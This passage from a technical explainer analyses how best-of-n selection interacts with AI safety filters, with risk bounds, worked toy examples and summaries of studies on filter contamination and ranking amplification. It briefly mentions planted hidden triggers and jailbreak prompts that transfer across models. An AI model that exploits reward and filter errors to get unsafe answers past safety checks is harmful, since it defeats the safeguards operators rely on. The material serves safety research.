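The probability of a harmful answer is at most R times the average for the safest s models. With R = 16 and an average of 1 in 10,000, that is 0.16%, the same as the bound for top-1/16 selection. Here, though, allowing the 16-fold increase protects against the unsafe models without improving quality. If the system then picks the best of n accepted answers, the bound is also multiplied by n.

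How often the algorithm declines to answer depends on how much the models agree. If it accepts each draw with probability Z, it declines after R draws with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. For R = 16, that is 0.3% if Z is 0.3 but 85% if Z is 0.01. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long texts. The models can also share weaknesses. An attacker would have to plant the same hidden trigger in more than k − s models, but some prompts that defeat safety training already work on many models at once.

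*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that tracks acceptance probabilities after failed attempts and excludes models that seem unsafe for the task. The variant has a proven limit on risk, which the operator can adjust.

### Irreversible harm and a smaller M

The simplest response is to select less. If the operator can tolerate harm with probability q per answer, M should be at most q/h. But the operator has to estimate h by testing. If N draws from p0 contain no harmful answer, h is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. After 30,000 clean draws, an operator who tolerates 0.1% can use M = 10. This assumes that the tests would have caught any harm and that later prompts resemble the tested ones. The second assumption fails in Cohen and colleagues' unprecedented situations.

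An operator can sometimes notice a reversible harm, repair it and lower M. An irreversible harm can't be repaired, so the system should be judged by how much it achieves before the first one. If the base policy has probability h of causing such a harm on each answer, then in the worst case top-1/M selection causes the first one after 1/(M h) answers on average. For h = 1 in 10,000, that is 10,000 answers without selection and 625 with M = 16.

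Suppose the first harm ends the system's use for good, and that harmless answers have Gaussian true rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which the score measures exactly. The total reward before the first harm is then roughly as follows:

| M | Average reward per answer | Answers before the first harm | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 2,500 | 3,200 |
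| 16 | 1.97 | 625 | 1,200 |

The total is highest at M = 2. Making harm rarer raises every total in proportion but doesn't change the best M. In this model, the best cut-off is the point at which an answer's true reward is zero, so M should be below 2 if ordinary answers are useful on average and above 2 if most of them are worthless. If the risk is unacceptable to the operator even at M = 1, limiting selection cannot reduce it enough, and the system needs a safer base policy or the option of not answering.

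## Selecting after an imperfect safety filter

An operator whose base policy sometimes writes harmful answers can try to remove them before ranking. The system draws n answers, a safety model rejects those that look harmful, and best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer that passed. If none passed, the system declines to answer. With a perfect filter, the operator could select as hard as they liked without causing harm, but real filters let some harmful answers through.

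*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) separates two sources of risk. Contamination is the share of unsafe answers among those the filter admits. Amplification is the extra risk from ranking those unsafe answers above safe ones.

Contamination is a problem even without ranking, as with the faulty programs that pass weak unit tests in the earlier example. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that weaker models produced more of these false passes. The same probably holds for safety. If a filter admits every safe answer and 1% of unsafe ones, and 1% of the base policy's answers are unsafe, then about 0.01% of the admitted answers are unsafe. That share rises to about 1% when half of the base policy's answers are unsafe.

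A filter lowers the worst case in proportion to what it catches. If 1% of answers are harmful and the filter catches 99% of those, best-of-16 returns a harmful answer at most 0.16% of the time, compared with at most 15% without a filter. But the worst case still grows with the number of samples, n, and how close the system comes to it depends on the reward scores.

### A contest between two upper tails

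Let A(t) be the probability that a draw from p0 is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let B(t) be the same for unsafe answers. For every t, the probability a of returning an unsafe answer satisfies

a ≥ (1 − A(t))ⁿ − (1 − A(t) − B(t))ⁿ

a ≤ 1 − (1 − B(t))ⁿ + (1 − A(t) − B(t))ⁿ.

The first line is the chance that some admitted unsafe answer in the pool is above t and no admitted safe answer is, in which case an unsafe answer must win. The second line is one minus the chance that some admitted safe answer is above t and no admitted unsafe answer is, in which case a safe answer must win. The operator can use a different t in each line to get the tightest limits.

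In Wachi and colleagues' toy problem, 39% of answers are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter rejects the other 60%. Safe answers have Gaussian scores with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.2. Unsafe answers that pass have a lower mean score, 0.2, but a larger standard deviation, 1. For 1,000 samples, the best choices of t give values of a between 57% and 76%, and numerical integration gives 69%.

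In Wachi and colleagues' simulations, unsafe selections rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192, and average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Picking at random among the answers the filter admitted kept the unsafe rate near the contamination level of 2.5%, so the ranking caused the rise. When they gave unsafe answers the same standard deviation as safe ones, unsafe selections disappeared by 32 samples.

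A test with very small pools would have been misleading, because when exactly two answers pass the filter, the higher-scoring one is unsafe only 1.4% of the time.

The general theorem allows the score level tₙ to rise with n. If the levels can be chosen so that n·A(tₙ) goes to zero and n·B(tₙ) goes to infinity, the probability of returning an unsafe answer tends to one. In a large pool, probably no safe answer then reaches the level, while many unsafe ones do. The proof substitutes tₙ into the lower bound, where the first term goes to one and the second to zero.

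"Heavier" here compares the two groups, so both tails can be light, as in the toy problem. If the score's errors are Gaussian with a larger standard deviation for unsafe answers, and true reward is bounded, the condition holds no matter how rarely the filter admits an unsafe answer. This applies Yano and colleagues' result about right and wrong answers to the answers that remain after filtering.

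### Two tiny errors

In such a case, the filter and the score can both have very small average errors. Suppose p0 has only two possible answers, an unsafe one with probability 1 in 10,000 and a safe one otherwise. Both have a true reward of 0. The unsafe answer's correct safety rating is 0, but the filter gives it 0.95, exactly the passing threshold. The reward model scores the safe answer 0 and the unsafe one 0.01. The root mean square error is 0.0095 for the filter and 0.0001 for the score.

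Best-of-n returns the unsafe answer whenever the pool contains it, as with the equally rare overrated answer at the start. With 46,000 samples, the pool contains the unsafe answer 99% of the time. The score's error could be even smaller without changing this figure. But for a fixed n, the risk approaches zero as the unsafe answer becomes rarer. Small average errors are therefore somewhat reassuring to an operator who draws 16 answers, but not to one who draws as many as the budget allows.

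### Limiting selection among the admitted answers

Let q be the contamination, and let C be the coverage coefficient measured against the filtered base policy, which is p0 restricted to answers that pass. Wachi and colleagues prove that any rule choosing among admitted answers satisfies

a ≤ q + √((C − 1)q(1 − q)).

This is the same as the earlier worst case for a limit on C, except that the filtered policy replaces p0. n does not appear in it. To keep C small, they clip the scores to a range of width R and apply the chi-squared-penalised rule to the admitted answers. With penalty weight b, this limits C to at most 1 + R/b.

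In the toy problem, R = 4 and b = 1 give a bound of 34% for every n, while the measured rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%. A better bound follows from a step in their proof, which shows that the rule never makes an admitted answer more than 1 + R/b times as likely as the filtered policy does. Hence

a ≤ (1 + R/b)q,

or 12.5% here. This bound is lower than the first whenever it is below 1. Weakening the penalty brings the problem back: at b = 0.02, the rule returned an unsafe answer 15% of the time with 8,192 samples.

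Neither bound reduces q itself. Even with C = 1, which means no selection by score at all, the system returns an unsafe answer with probability q. Wachi and colleagues bound q using the filter's root mean square error under p0:

q ≤ error² / (threshold² × pass rate).

In the toy problem this gives 4.1%, but the true value is 2.5%. Only changing the filter or the base policy can lower the contamination.

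### One set of answers, two reward models

Wachi and colleagues then drew 256 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for each of 714 prompts from three benchmarks of harmful requests. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard, a public safety classifier, and ranked them with a reward model called Beaver. They used the classifier from HarmBench, one of the benchmarks, to determine which answers were really unsafe, and then split the unsafe selections into those where no safe answer had passed the filter and those where an unsafe answer outscored every safe one that had.

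| Selection | Unsafe answers returned | No safe answer passed | Unsafe outscored safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Best-of-256, Beaver | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Best-of-256, Skywork | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

These rates exclude cases where the system declined to answer. With Beaver, a larger pool almost always contained a safe alternative, but an unsafe answer was increasingly likely to be ranked above it. With a Skywork reward model, harder selection made the system safer. The candidates, the filter's decisions and the safety labels were the same in both cases, so only the difference in ranking can explain the opposite trends. Beaver comes from a project that trains separate models for helpfulness and harm, so its reward may favour answers that comply with a harmful request.

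The rise with Beaver is modest for a 256-fold increase in samples and far from the near-certainty in the theorem. Unsafe selections also rose with a different filter, ShieldGemma, from 12.1% to 14.8%. The prompts were all adversarial, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, and some of the measured contamination may come from mistakes by the HarmBench classifier.

The filter's accuracy and the amount of contamination were the same in both cases, so the reversal means that no general rule can set the selection strength from these alone. With Skywork, the pessimistic rule returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, more often than best-of-256 did. The rule's guarantee protects against rankings like Beaver's, but the rule gives up some of the benefit of rankings like Skywork's.

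To tell the cases apart, an operator needs safety labels for high-scoring answers that passed the filter. If safe answers above some score level appear five times per pool on average, and unsafe ones once per hundred pools, the upper bound implies that best-of-n returns an unsafe answer at most about 1.7% of the time. This holds only for the pool size tested, because larger pools reach higher scores, where unsafe answers could outnumber safe ones.

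### When the samples are not independent

The analysis assumes that the system draws all its candidates independently from a fixed policy, filters them once and ranks them. A candidate can be a long plan if the system draws complete plans this way. Beam search, tree search and agents that revise their own work do not fit this assumption, because earlier scores influence what they try next. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such methods amplify filter errors more, but they neither prove nor measure this.

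Khattar and colleagues observed the same mechanism in their robot simulations, where the system filters and ranks again every few steps. They kept only the actions that the flawed simulator predicted to be safe and chose the one with the most predicted progress. When predicted object positions were noisy, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because the count omits decisions where no candidate passed the filter, which are more common with five candidates. With an accurate simulator and the ordinary combined score, increasing the candidates from one to 75 reduced the share of attempts with a violation from 10.3% to 4.5%.

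### Guarantees that take the safety signal as correct

Two other methods offer safety guarantees for selection, but both treat the safety model's output as the truth.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the filter with a penalty. A cost model rates each answer's harmfulness c, and the system ranks answers by s − λc. The operator sets a limit on average harmfulness. Under the exponentially tilted policy, average harmfulness falls as λ rises, at a rate equal to the variance of c divided by T. A binary search can therefore find the smallest λ that meets the limit.

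Their theorem gives only a very loose bound on the error in estimating λ from a sample. With the 20 answers per prompt that they used, the theorem's conditions cannot hold if the largest possible combined score is as large as T. The method worked better in practice than the theorem suggests. For a small Llama model with a budget of −4, it set λ to 0.6, and best-of-20 had an average cost of −4.13.

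This guarantee assumes that the cost model is right and that only the average matters. With an average of −4.13, the system would still be within budget if the cost of one answer in 200 rose to +20. A strict budget also makes the ranking more sensitive to the cost model's mistakes. With a budget of −4.5, the method needed λ = 17.4, so underestimating an answer's cost by 0.5 raises its combined score by 8.7.

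Changing λ made little difference to the harmlessness of best-of-n answers when GPT-4o-mini judged them. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge hardly distinguishing harmlessness from helpfulness. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models they prefer. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a real gain in safety then depends on learned cost models.

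In *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) set a safety budget for every answer instead of for the average. Their system subtracts safety costs from the budget as the text grows and gives an infinite penalty to any answer that exhausts it. If the best policy has a finite expected penalty, it must stay within the budget with probability one, because any chance of exhausting it would make the expectation infinite. "Almost surely safe" therefore means within budget with probability one, as measured by the given cost function. The theorem also assumes that some policy can meet the budget and that the system finds the best policy.

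The two kinds of budget gave different results in their experiments. For Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, best-of-500 with a cost penalty had a lower average cost than best-of-500 with the per-answer budget (−1.27 versus 0.42), but it kept fewer answers within budget (52% versus 66%).

The full method uses beam search, extending 128 partial answers by 32 tokens at a time and keeping the best quarter. It raised the share of answers within budget from 29% to 91% for Alpaca, and from 76% to 100% for Beaver-7B, a safety-trained model. But the cost model that guided the search also scored the results, so these figures measure how often answers met the budget by that model's scores, not how many of the approved answers were harmful. Measuring that contamination would require a safety judge not used in the search. If an attempt finds no acceptable continuation, the system avoids the tokens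 it has just tried. Wachi and colleagues' analysis excludes this kind of adaptive search. Ji and colleagues leave prompts designed to defeat safety training to later work.
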